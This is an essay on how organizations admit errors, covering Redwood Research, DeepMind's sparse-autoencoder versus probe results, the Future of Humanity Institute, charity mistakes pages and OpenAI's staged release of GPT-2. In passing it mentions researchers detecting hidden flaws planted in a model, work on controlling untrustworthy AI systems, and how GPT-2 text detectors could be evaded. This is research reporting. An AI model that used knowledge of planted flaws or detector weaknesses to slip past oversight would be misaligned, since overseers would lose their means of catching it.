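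Some consequences of the failure became public only in January 2026, with the publication of *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a four-hour conversation in which Buck Shlegeris, who helped found Redwood, and Greenblatt discussed the organization's history. Shlegeris called its early plan to double its technical staff every six months "foolish" in hindsight. Redwood had about six people in mid-2021 and about 20, including interns, a year later. By the time it wrote its best-known paper, on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, it was down to four full-time staff. Everyone who had worked on adversarial training had left, mainly, Shlegeris said, because the project had not gone very well. Most of this happened after the September 2022 post, so Ziegler can hardly be faulted for leaving it out.

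### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Redwood's other large project of 2022 was in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. At the end of the year, Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt lost much of their confidence in that work. They came to believe that researchers should always check whether a simple method does as well as a complicated one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran such a check on its own favoured method and published the result in March 2025.

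The method was the sparse autoencoder. A language model represents text internally as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognize. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to an idea, such as a place name or a hostile tone. The DeepMind team had put a lot of work into the method, and in 2024 it released hundreds of autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models under the name Gemma Scope.

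The team tested how well detectors built from the autoencoders' features could spot harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. They compared these detectors with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight, adds up the results and gives a yes or no. Learning the weights from labelled examples and running the probe both take little compute. The probes did very well, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, while the autoencoder-based detectors did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar kinds. Training new autoencoders on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

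The team concluded that it should lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. It kept them as a tool and reported that they had helped find flaws in datasets. But it no longer expected them to transform the field, and it suspected that other researchers had over-invested in them too. The team based its conclusion on a specific result, and its reasons were open to challenge.

The best challenge to the DeepMind result is that it tested for harmful intent. Researchers already know to look for this and can label examples of it, which is what probes need. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued later in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are poor at acting on known concepts but useful for discovering unknown ones, which a probe can't do without labels. The DeepMind result doesn't contradict this, but it weakens the case for using autoencoders to detect dangers that developers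 can already describe, which was one of the reasons for wanting them.

In December 2025 the team's leader, Neel Nanda, and his colleagues described a broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, towards problems where they could measure whether interpretability helped. Although the team had deprioritized autoencoders, it released new ones for Gemma 3 that same month.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt recorded their conversation before that announcement, some months before its release, and already thought Nanda's view was close to their own. Greenblatt complained that the field had shifted its goals without saying so. Years earlier, some researchers had talked of translating whole models into understandable code, and he wondered whether they had given up on that. He was particularly worried about Anthropic, where he thought some people had expected interpretability to solve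 most safety problems. In recent work there, researchers had found hidden flaws planted in a model by noticing single active features, and he suspected that much weaker tools would have worked as well. Redwood competes with these groups for ideas and staff, so this is a rival's opinion, but a comparison with simple methods could test it.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, and it did much to make the risks of advanced AI an academic subject. It closed in April 2024. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, wrote its final report.

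The institute said that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Sandberg wrote that the bureaucracy's rigid rules and slow decisions gradually suffocated an institute used to moving fast. He also blamed the institute for putting too little effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty, and for misjudging several times how its messages would sound to other parts of the university. He added that it kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew.

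Closure probably made the report franker about the university, since an institute that still needed Oxford's permission to hire could hardly have published the complaint about bureaucracy. It is less clear that closure made the institute more open about its own mistakes. Its former staff still had careers and reputations to protect, and Sandberg's admissions are easy to forgive, since few readers will think badly of philosophers for being poor at office politics. He named no decision that a particular person should have made differently, and without the correspondence between the institute and the faculty, outsiders cannot tell how much of the breakdown was the institute's fault.

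### Who signed, how soon and on what evidence

| | Redwood | DeepMind team | Future of Humanity Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | The project's leader, writing as "we" for the team | Named researchers, for their team | One researcher, partly giving his own opinion |
| When | Four months after the first paper | Less than a year after the Gemma Scope release | At closure, four years after the hiring freeze |
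| What outsiders can check | Code and data linked from the paper, and examples of failures | Reported results, and public autoencoders and models to test | A narrative, with little published from the university's side |

None of these documents is quite the judgment of a whole institution. The DeepMind post gave the views of a research team, not of Google, and Google had no product or promise that depended on sparse autoencoders. This probably made the post easier to publish. Researchers expect some experiments to fail, and a team that reports a failure clearly can gain respect. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, praised Redwood's September post in a later review for avoiding the temptation to present research in a positive light. He thought Redwood had made no similar errors since.

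Sandberg had the harder job because his account of the quarrel with the faculty is difficult to check. Readers who doubt the DeepMind result can run a probe on a Gemma model, but to check his account they would have to ask the people involved. When an organization publishes its evidence, how soon it admits an error also matters less, because readers can find the error themselves. The reader who questioned Redwood's first post had worked out from its figures, months before Ziegler's correction, that the attackers were still winning.

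## Mistakes pages and what outside checks found missing from them

Readers can rerun DeepMind's comparison on a public model, but they cannot rerun a charity's grant program or ask everyone it advised what they would have done without its advice. GiveWell, CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can have each published a running list of their own mistakes. The lists are long and often frank, but several times someone has checked the underlying facts and found that an error was larger than the organization had thought or had reported.

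### What GiveWell puts on its page

GiveWell tries to list preventable errors that may have affected its decisions and that led it to change something. It makes a special effort to include any that might cause donors to reconsider giving. It leaves out missteps that mainly hurt its own productivity or growth, and it asks readers to report anything it has missed.

The rule makes sense because donors deciding where to give have little use for a list of late office moves. Read literally, though, it would exclude errors that GiveWell found and did nothing about, which are the kind donors would most want to see. GiveWell does not apply it that strictly. Since 2024 it has had an open entry on its failure to estimate how the health programs it funds overlap, and the entry describes only plans for fixing this. It also lists errors that did little harm beyond reducing its output, such as completing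 fewer research reports in 2014 than it had projected.

The November 2025 version of GiveWell's mistakes page lists 11 major issues and 32 smaller ones. GiveWell doesn't explain how it tells them apart, and some of its choices are surprising. In late 2021 it forecast that it would raise $1 billion a year by 2025, and it told donors that it was holding money back because it expected more than it could spend well. It now calls the forecast a "massive overestimate". In November 2021 it also announced that it would carry over about $110 million into 2022, but only $18 million turned out to be available for grants, with about $40 million more to come. GiveWell believes the publicity reduced donations, and that more money would have saved more lives. It lists both errors as smaller issues, along with a flaw in its analysis of mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that could have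 inflated its estimate of their value by 15 to 30 percent. The first major issue is its failure to publish research that it doubts would have changed any recommendation. The ranking seems to depend more on how badly an error violated GiveWell's values, especially transparency, than on how much harm it did.

Each entry has a dated heading, under which GiveWell explains how it fell short and then what it did about it, with the month it posted each part. While a problem is still open, GiveWell adds dated updates underneath and leaves the earlier text alone. This keeps some outdated text on the page, such as a promise to replace GiveWell's star ratings for charities "by December 2010", but it lets anyone compare what GiveWell promised with what it did.

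Someone other than the person who made the error prompted many of the entries. Deworm the World, one of GiveWell's top charities in 2018, pointed out a spreadsheet mistake from that year that had led GiveWell to recommend $100,000 too much for it. Malaria experts warned that nets might wear out sooner than GiveWell assumed. Three entries came from a red-teaming exercise, in which GiveWell looked for flaws in its own case for its top charities. In *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, GiveWell scores its own follow-up out of ten, giving itself 5 for simplifying its models, 4 for investigating factors the models may miss and 7 for considering what happens when a charity stops paying families to vaccinate their children. Self-assigned scores can be generous, but a low one still gives donors more information than an assurance that work continues.

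### Seven years of one entry

The first major issue began in early 2016, when GiveWell started reviewing the evidence on a large number of programs to decide which deserved a closer look. Most of the reviews stayed in internal documents because staff thought their time was better spent assessing new opportunities than preparing old work for publication. In December 2018 GiveWell called this a "substantial failure to be transparent" and said it planned to make progress in 2020.

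GiveWell posted nothing in 2020. In its next update, in September 2023, it acknowledged the gap and described what had improved. It now expected to publish a page on every grant it recommended, and in 2022 it had set deadlines for doing so. Pages on grants to its top charities usually appeared within three months. In November 2025 it reported that 22 grant pages had missed the three-month target, 8 of them for grants approved more than six months earlier. But it had published 50 grant pages between February and September 2025, more than in all of 2024.

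GiveWell's 2018 admission concerned reviews of programs, while the figures in its updates are mostly counts of pages about grants. GiveWell said in 2023 that research on programs was where it most needed to speed up, and in 2025 it counted 11 new reports on programs or research questions. It did not say in either update how many of the reviews from 2016 to 2018 were still private. Readers of the entry can tell that GiveWell publishes far more than it used to, but not whether the failure it admitted has ended.

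According to a neighboring entry, GiveWell also failed to publish many of its preliminary evaluations of charities between 2017 and 2019. In 2020 it announced that it never would, because they were out of date and the charities would gain nothing from checking them. That was candid and probably sensible, but it also means the backlog ended because GiveWell had waited so long that the evaluations were no longer worth publishing.

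### Pages that stopped

80,000 Hours built its page from its annual reviews, listing errors by year without ranking them. It has no stated rule about what to leave out, and the page includes much that GiveWell would omit. 80,000 Hours spent hundreds of staff hours on office searches that it abandoned, and its chief executive did too much of an office set-up personally. It removed a newsletter sign-up box from its homepage and lost about 40 percent of new subscriptions for eight months. It also reports that, before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biological research. The person advised later published work and came to regret it, fearing that it might help lay the ground for dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours also says that it regrets having promoted the founder of FTX. Readers have to separate the serious errors from the trivial ones themselves, but a broad list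 has the advantage that nobody at 80,000 Hours had to guess which errors outsiders would care about.

On its mistakes page, CEA concentrates on errors that affected outsiders. It warns that it does not list every way in which its projects were "inefficient or suboptimal", a phrase that became important when a critic tested the page. Unlike GiveWell, CEA opens with the underlying problems that it thinks caused many of the others. It cites having 20 staff and at least ten time-consuming projects at the start of 2019, and five chief executives or directors between 2016 and 2019. This diagnosis helps readers judge whether another error is likely, which they could not do from a list of separate incidents.

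Giving What We Can, which was once part of CEA, has nearly the same rule as CEA. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, explains in *Our Mistakes* that it took GiveWell and 80,000 Hours as its models.

| | Last update | Stated limits | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | November 2025 | Leaves out errors that mainly cost it productivity or growth | Active, with links to earlier versions |
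| Giving Green | July 2025 | None | Active |
| CEA | January 2024 | Mostly errors that affected outsiders, not every inefficiency | Stopped, with a notice |
| Giving What We Can | April 2023 | Mostly errors that affected outsiders, not every inefficiency | No update since, and no notice |
| 80,000 Hours | Early 2023 | None | Stopped, with a notice |

80,000 Hours says it still reflects on its mistakes internally and that its organizational reviews are now the best public source on them. These reviews can include admissions, but their authors decide how much space to give errors relative to achievements. Each review also covers only one period, so readers have to find and compare several to learn whether a problem came back. CEA offers no replacement for its mistakes page.

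80,000 Hours is the closest of these organizations to AI safety, but the entries on its mistakes page end about two years before it announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI. The page still describes how, in 2020, it promoted other careers and problems to try to correct the impression that it cared mainly about AI. A note from July 2022 adds that its recent content had, if anything, understated the priority it gave to AI. Both statements were presumably accurate when 80,000 Hours wrote them, but someone who relied on them today would misjudge the organization badly.

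Giving What We Can's mistakes page has a less noticeable omission: it doesn't mention a delay in paying Giving Green's grants, whose money it handled until 2025. According to Giving Green, the two agreed in October 2024 to pay out a $10 million gift in two rounds, in December and early 2025. Giving What We Can's checks on the recipients took longer than planned, and many were not paid until May. Giving Green says the delay probably made it hard for some to plan their work. It lists the delay as its own mistake but also explains Giving What We Can's part in it. Giving What We Can may see the episode differently.

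### The career changes that 80,000 Hours counted

80,000 Hours measured its success mainly by counting people who had changed their careers because of its advice, and it rated each change by how much good it expected the change to do. The rating depends on what the person would have done otherwise. If a graduate would have moved into AI safety anyway, the advice achieved little, even if the graduate is grateful for it.

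Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), contacted some of the people whose career changes were rated most valuable in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review and asked them in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. According to 80,000 Hours, some of them credited it with a much smaller role than it had claimed. It concluded that it had been too credulous, especially about people who already had ties to effective altruism, because the movement often helps people change careers by other routes. When it reassessed its highest-rated changes, five no longer met the standard.

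80,000 Hours also found other faults. When its advice only sped up a move that someone would have made later, it had not properly allowed for the skills and experience the person would have gained in the meantime. It had calculated its own costs in a confused way that probably made the results look better. Its standards had changed over the years, so the same score meant different things at different times, and many donors had never found the scoring system useful. It called its credulity the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. That year it put roughly one full-time employee's work into two replacement systems, and it admitted that it had not finished one of them.

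80,000 Hours was unsure how far to revise its view in light of Cotra's twofold estimate, though it thought its new standard was close to hers. Cotra succeeded because she could question the people concerned. An outsider reading the published case studies would have seen only what 80,000 Hours itself believed.

### An audit of CEA from public records

In September 2022, an anonymous member of the effective-altruism movement published a long audit of CEA's community-building projects as an entry in a contest for criticism of the movement. The auditor worked almost entirely from public posts and web pages, and CEA staff read drafts and could check the facts. The auditor mainly complained that CEA repeated its errors because it rarely evaluated its projects in public. The auditor also thought CEA usually understated how often it had erred, how badly and for how long.

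The clearest example involves two CEA grant programs. EA Grants paid for individuals' projects, and Community Building Grants paid people to organize local groups. In December 2017 CEA announced a budget of about $2.6 million for EA Grants in 2018, but it gave away about $850,000. For 2019 it announced $3.7 million for the two programs together, but it paid out about $875,000 through Community Building Grants and about $200,000 through EA Grants. Altogether, CEA granted about $2 million of the roughly $6 million it had announced.

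The shortfall mattered because other people relied on the announcements. In spring 2018 Nick Beckstead, who was stepping down as manager of two other funds, advised people with small projects to apply to EA Grants, which at the time considered only projects that someone had referred to it. The auditor also cites accounts of donors who passed over projects because EA Grants had not funded them, although those projects had never had a chance to apply.

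When the auditor examined CEA's page, it mentioned neither the shortfall nor EA Ventures, an earlier scheme to introduce new projects to donors, which attracted about 100 applications in 2015 and moved about $100,000. EA Ventures closed in 2016 without an announcement, and the first public acknowledgement the auditor could find was a forum comment the following February. The auditor suspected the scheme failed because it had no committed money.

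One of its founders replied that this had never been a secret, since the launch announcement told donors they could decline any project. He objected to a tone that suggested something improper, but agreed that he should have written an explanation when he closed the scheme. The auditor apologized for any such suggestion, but said they had assumed at the time that at least some money was committed.

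### What CEA changed and what it declined to change

CEA revised its page around the time the audit came out, and the auditor welcomed the revision. Comparing the audit with the page's January 2024 version shows much of what changed.

| Subject | Before the audit | CEA, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Running too many projects | A problem until 2016 | A problem from 2016 to 2020 |
| Reopening of EA Grants in 2018 | One missed date | "Several times" |
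| Neglect of Giving What We Can | Late repairs and fewer messages to members | Also slower growth in pledges and donations |
| Shortfall in Community Building Grants | Not mentioned | "Substantially less" than expected, with no figure |
| Shortfall in EA Grants | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EA Ventures | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

CEA also added admissions that the auditor had shown to be missing. It admitted that it had never published an assessment of its EA Grants awards, despite promising one several times. It also added an admission about EA Funds, a platform through which donors let experts choose charities for them. When CEA launched the platform in February 2017, it said it would count it a success if it raised $1 million in the first quarter. Eighteen months later, CEA called the platform very successful for having passed on more than $5 million, although raising $1 million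 a quarter would have brought in $6 million by then. CEA now concedes that it lowered its standard for success after the fact.

CEA absorbed Giving What We Can in 2016 and then gave it little staff time. The auditor cited a 2018 estimate that this had slowed the growth in pledges by 25 to 70 percent, and CEA has since corrected its account to say that it probably did slow growth. Giving What We Can's own page, last updated seven months after the audit, is milder. It describes the same neglect in what looks like CEA's older wording, and mentions a broken form and outdated statistics but not slower growth.

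Max Dalton, CEA's executive director at the time, answered the audit in detail. He said CEA had added many of the mistakes to its page, including old ones its staff had not known about, and had deliberately left out others. He explained that a page needs limits and that he would have called some of what the auditor listed as mistakes suboptimal instead. That distinction is reasonable for a slow website or a clumsy form, but harder to accept for grant programs that gave away a third of what CEA had announced, because the announcements were public promises that other people acted on.

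Dalton also declined to publish CEA's internal review of the EA Grants awards. He argued that the program had plainly had serious problems, so other grantmakers would learn little from it, and that writing it up would take staff time. CEA had already told its board and main funders. The auditor thought that even a count of how many grants had worked would help others. Their underlying disagreement was about whom CEA answers to. Dalton thought that a few well-informed people could hold it to account better than public discussion could. The auditor replied that CEA runs some things on behalf of the whole movement, such as its main introductory website, and that a board whose priorities differ from the members' is poorly suited to protecting their interests.

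He had some evidence from an Open Philanthropy survey of people in the movement, which he read as showing that CEA's work with local groups was valuable. The auditor replied that the survey might show that groups are valuable without showing which of CEA's forms of support helped them. By then CEA had been supporting groups for six years and had never compared those it helped with similar ones it did not.

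Because it had missed so many public deadlines, CEA decided that by default it would stop announcing timelines and budgets until it was fairly sure of meeting them. This should reduce the number of broken promises, but it also makes later errors harder to see. The auditor had compared CEA's spending with its published budgets, which nobody can do if the budgets aren't published. The auditor objected that people who run local groups need some idea of CEA's plans, and suggested that it give cautious estimates with wide ranges. Dalton answered that CEA still announced its plans for most programs soon after making them.

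### Errors that internal checks caught

Giving What We Can's records, which rely on members to report their donations, contained a $96 million error that outsiders did not find. The organization says the misreported donation never entered its impact evaluations. It later corrected the past entries and set up an alert for very large reported gifts.

The impact evaluation that exposed the error was years late. Giving What We Can published none between 2016 and 2023, and it lists that delay as a separate mistake. The CEA auditor had also complained about the delay and learned that an evaluation was already under way. So there was outside pressure, but the discovery was a by-product of routine work that the organization had put off.

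GiveWell caught its own error much faster. In 2025 it began publishing "lookbacks", which compare the results of past grants with its forecasts, usually two or three years after the grant. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), published on July 9, covered two grantees. One was New Incentives, which makes small payments to caregivers in northern Nigeria who have their children vaccinated. On July 21 GiveWell found an error in its estimate of how many deaths its grants to New Incentives had prevented.

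GiveWell left the faulty review, *Lookback* (2025), online with a warning at the top. In that version, it wrote that it was still trying to understand the error but expected its main conclusion to hold, that the grants had prevented substantially more deaths than it had forecast. GiveWell was right to warn readers at once, but unwise to predict the outcome of a check it had not finished, because this put pressure on its staff to confirm the prediction. It released the corrected version in October and announced it on its mailing list. By then it had found several errors in how it had "framed and calculated" the estimates (GiveWell, 2025).

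New Incentives' staff had reviewed the lookback before it was first published, but their review evidently did not prevent the mistakes. They knew the program well but had no particular reason to look for faults in a favorable estimate. At a public event in June 2026, GiveWell's staff conceded that the organization had not always assessed its past grants as well as it should have, according to its *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026).

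A reader also questioned GiveWell's estimate that the program had prevented 27,000 deaths, which he thought was implausible. GiveWell had mentioned 1.5 million children and assumed that about 81 percent of those enrolled would have been vaccinated without the payments. That left about 285,000 children vaccinated because of the program, and even if vaccines prevented the deaths of 5 in every 100 of them, the total would be only about 14,000. GiveWell replied that 1.5 million was the enrolment for a single year and that it expected 6.3 million between 2020 and 2026, which gives an upper limit of about 60,000 deaths on the same assumptions. The reader accepted this but pointed out that the larger enrolment number, which readers needed to test the estimate, did not seem to be in the article.

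GiveWell's mistakes page, which it updated the month after the correction, has no entry for the lookbacks. GiveWell does say there that it doesn't list every small research mistake it corrects, and people who read the lookback see the correction. But someone who used the mistakes page to judge GiveWell's reliability wouldn't learn that it found an error in a headline result within two weeks of publishing that result and didn't publish a correction until October.

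GiveWell also pays people to look for errors. It ran a contest in 2022 for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates and has commissioned outside experts, including one on iron and anemia whose report followed up a contest entry. According to *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest*, GiveWell expected one clean-water program's cost-effectiveness to shift by very roughly 5 to 10 percent, and thought the entries unlikely to add or remove any recommended charity. One explanation for these small changes is that the estimates were already sound. Another is that critics who start from an organization's own spreadsheet mostly find small errors. Cotra, by contrast, found an error of a factor of two by going back to the people the numbers described.

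### Whether a partial page is worse than none

The auditor concluded that CEA's page had been "worse than nothing" and that CEA should either make it accurate or take it down. This reasoning drew on a worry Joshua Monrad raised when the contest opened, that criticism without action can do harm because it makes an organization look receptive when nothing is happening. A page that leaves out the main failures and plays down the rest may have the same effect, because readers who see a long list of regrets may assume they know the worst and stop looking.

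Dalton thought a relatively complete page was better than none, and invited other people's views. One argument for his position is that the audit relied on the page. The auditor quoted it throughout, took many of the problems from it and found inaccuracies by comparing its wording with older posts. If CEA had published nothing, the auditor would have had fewer leads and no official account to contradict. In a footnote, the auditor acknowledged part of this, calling the page valuable as evidence of how CEA described its mistakes but very bad as a description of them.

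Even a vague entry on a mistakes page tells something to readers who would never have searched the movement's forum, but the page leaves readers worse off if it persuades them to skip a search they would otherwise have done. Neither side had evidence about which kind of reader is more common.

The auditor's verdict is fair for the entries that misled readers. CEA wrote that it had run too many projects only until 2016, and that it had missed a single date for EA Grants, which gave readers false beliefs they would not otherwise have had. Omitting EA Ventures left readers no more ignorant than before, and CEA had warned them that the list was incomplete. CEA has since corrected the worst of the misleading entries, and the remaining problems are mostly missing figures.

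CEA could also have quoted its critic, as Giving Green did. In 2020, Giving Green recommended the Sunrise Movement Education Fund, a climate campaign group. A commenter argued in January 2021 that Sunrise had been a great bet four years earlier but no longer was. Giving Green dropped the recommendation that year. On its page, it quotes the commenter at some length, says which parts of the criticism it still rejects, and accepts that the commenter was right about the timing. CEA links to the audit, which includes the figures CEA left out, at the foot of its page and calls it thorough, but doesn't say which findings it accepts.

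Outdated entries are now a bigger problem on these pages than missing ones. CEA ends many of its entries with a "Current status" line, saying for instance that several people now monitor the inbox that nobody had read in 2021. Such a line stays accurate only while somebody keeps checking it, and CEA warns that the page may be out of date without saying which lines are. GiveWell's entries age better because they are dated. Even if GiveWell never updates its page again, it will still be true that in December 2018 it planned to make progress on its unpublished research in 2020.

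## OpenAI's reversals on staged release and openness

OpenAI has changed its mind about when to withhold a model and how much research to share. These changes are harder to follow than GiveWell's because readers have to piece them together from blog posts, interviews and a Reddit thread from the past decade. On both subjects, OpenAI's leaders have changed their account of the past as well as their policy.

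### Withholding GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and by early 2019 the model could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

When OpenAI announced the model on February 14, it said it feared people would use it for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and gave researchers a version with about 8 percent as many parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It also acknowledged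 that other researchers could reproduce the model, so withholding it could only buy time.

When OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019, it did not say that it would release larger ones. It announced that policy in May, calling it "staged release", and MIT Technology Review later wrote that OpenAI had "revised its stance". By November, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, also described the February release as the first stage. The staff may have intended this from the start, but they did not say so publicly until May.

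| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four models and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

In May OpenAI had counted the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It later used the higher figures shown here.

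### What OpenAI learned in nine months

Between releases, OpenAI let researchers at four institutions study the larger models. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested how believable people found GPT-2's news stories. In their early work, a person picked out the best samples, as a propagandist might, and 72 percent of one group judged the resulting articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. In the August post that released the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that results like these made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

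Kreps and McCain then repeated the work without hand-picking the outputs, which is closer to how a spammer would use the model. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI concluded that the full model was only slightly more credible than the 774-million model, and this made it more inclined to release the full model. But OpenAI had itself released the 774-million model three months earlier. The full model's gain over the 355-million model, released in May, was more than four times as large.

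Efforts to detect generated text were less reassuring. In August OpenAI had written that a detector would probably need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 percent of the time to be useful, but its best detector in November was right about 95 percent of the time. If such a detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, a site with a million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. OpenAI said the detector was not good enough to use alone. It published the detector anyway to help other researchers, and admitted that this would also help people who wanted to evade it.

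Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen texts. The researchers fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it produced propaganda consistent with each ideology.

The case for release therefore depended mostly on how little misuse OpenAI could find. Its staff watched public forums with a history of organizing disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted these discussions, which had declined by mid-May. If so, OpenAI drew possible abusers' attention to GPT-2 by explaining why it was withholding the model.

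In the same report, OpenAI wrote that threats from less skilled abusers "are not as immediate as we previously thought". This was the closest it came in 2019 to saying it had misjudged the danger. It did not say the same about states and well-funded criminal groups, which it could not observe, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

OpenAI was also losing its ability to delay access to models like GPT-2. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Two students published a similar model, partly to prove that they could. Another student, Connor Leahy, planned to publish one but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy no longer works once a company has described a model and released smaller versions, because a motivated group can rebuild the full model.

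None of this shows whether the caution was necessary. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or people may have used the nine months to prepare. OpenAI could not compare what happened with what would have happened if it had released everything in February.

### Hype, or the trial of a norm

Many academics who worked on language made up their minds within a day. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarized their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, told OpenAI it was doing the "opposite of open", according to Packt Hub. She accused it of spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, called the announcement a "win-win-win" for OpenAI. He thought the research was good, but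 he also thought that withholding the model inflated its importance, prevented replication and let OpenAI talk about saving the world.

OpenAI gave the critics some evidence. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI let a few news outlets try a demonstration of GPT-2 when most researchers could not examine the model. OpenAI also hand-picked its published samples, though it said so in a footnote. The replications suggest that GPT-2 was not as far ahead of other work as the headlines implied.

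The claim that GPT-2 was nothing special is harder to defend. A former OpenAI intern wrote in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that in late 2016 he had searched his own system's output for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. He was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. He knew some of the people involved, so he was not a neutral judge, but anyone could read the story and compare it with the output of earlier systems.

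OpenAI's defenders answered the critics that, whatever the danger of GPT-2, AI researchers would eventually build something they should not simply publish, and they needed practice in making that decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* called weighing the impact and misuse of released models "the only sustainable path" for AI research. OpenAI had made a similar argument in February, citing biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers had long debated what to publish.

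Hype is a poor explanation of the whole episode, because a publicity stunt would not have required nine months of work with outside researchers or a report that played down the original fear. Still, a company can worry about misuse and enjoy the headlines at the same time. The trial of staged release also had some influence on other developers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, GROVER, in stages, and the software company Salesforce published a model with an analysis of its social effects.

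*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report, describes staged release as a tactic that some researchers dispute and others still recommend. As an example of the method's limits, she cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only through a hosted service in 2022. Someone leaked the model itself 12 days later.

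### Whether OpenAI called the caution a mistake

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, writing that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and hoped other developers would find a complete staged release a useful test case. In August it had said that it planned to release the full model within months unless partners' findings or misuse changed its mind, and neither did. Much of the press took the release as a climbdown. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) announced that the model was out. OpenAI had not called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" in its February announcement, but the phrase stuck, and by that standard OpenAI had plainly changed its mind.

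OpenAI looked back again in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), after almost two years of selling access to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, through an online service. It had stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model, often in ways it had not foreseen or had not expected to be common. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people using the model to promote dubious medical products and role-play racist fantasies.

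In that post, OpenAI admitted several errors. It had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It had been slow to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy. It had also limited the length of the text that customers could generate, because it thought propagandists wanted long articles, but found that the limits made little difference. It now suspected that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater risk.

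These admissions are specific, and most of them name OpenAI's own conduct as the cause. But OpenAI did not judge its handling of GPT-2, which it mentioned only as early work on misuse. Its experience with GPT-3 supports both sides of the 2019 argument. Disinformation mattered less than OpenAI had feared, as the critics would have predicted. But OpenAI found hundreds of abusers because GPT-3 ran on its own systems, where it could monitor customers and cut them off. With GPT-2, it could only look for misuse on forums, so finding little in 2019 is weak evidence that little occurred.

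In March 2025, OpenAI came closest to calling its caution with GPT-2 a mistake. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to practice for AGI is on today's weaker systems, by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said was its approach with GPT-2. It now expected progress to be continuous, and thought the best way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from it.

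OpenAI seems to have changed the wording soon after publication. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quoted a version in which the caution was "disproportionate". In the later version, "safety lessons come from" such caution, and OpenAI only "initially" withheld GPT-2. The later version is more accurate and less like an admission. Mowshowitz worried that people would remember only that OpenAI had "looked silly" in 2019, without understanding what had been wrong with the decision.

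Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 announcements and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected the whole account. He said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current philosophy because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also wrote that "none of it" was based on expecting a sudden leap to AGI. Nolan reported that Brundage feared OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

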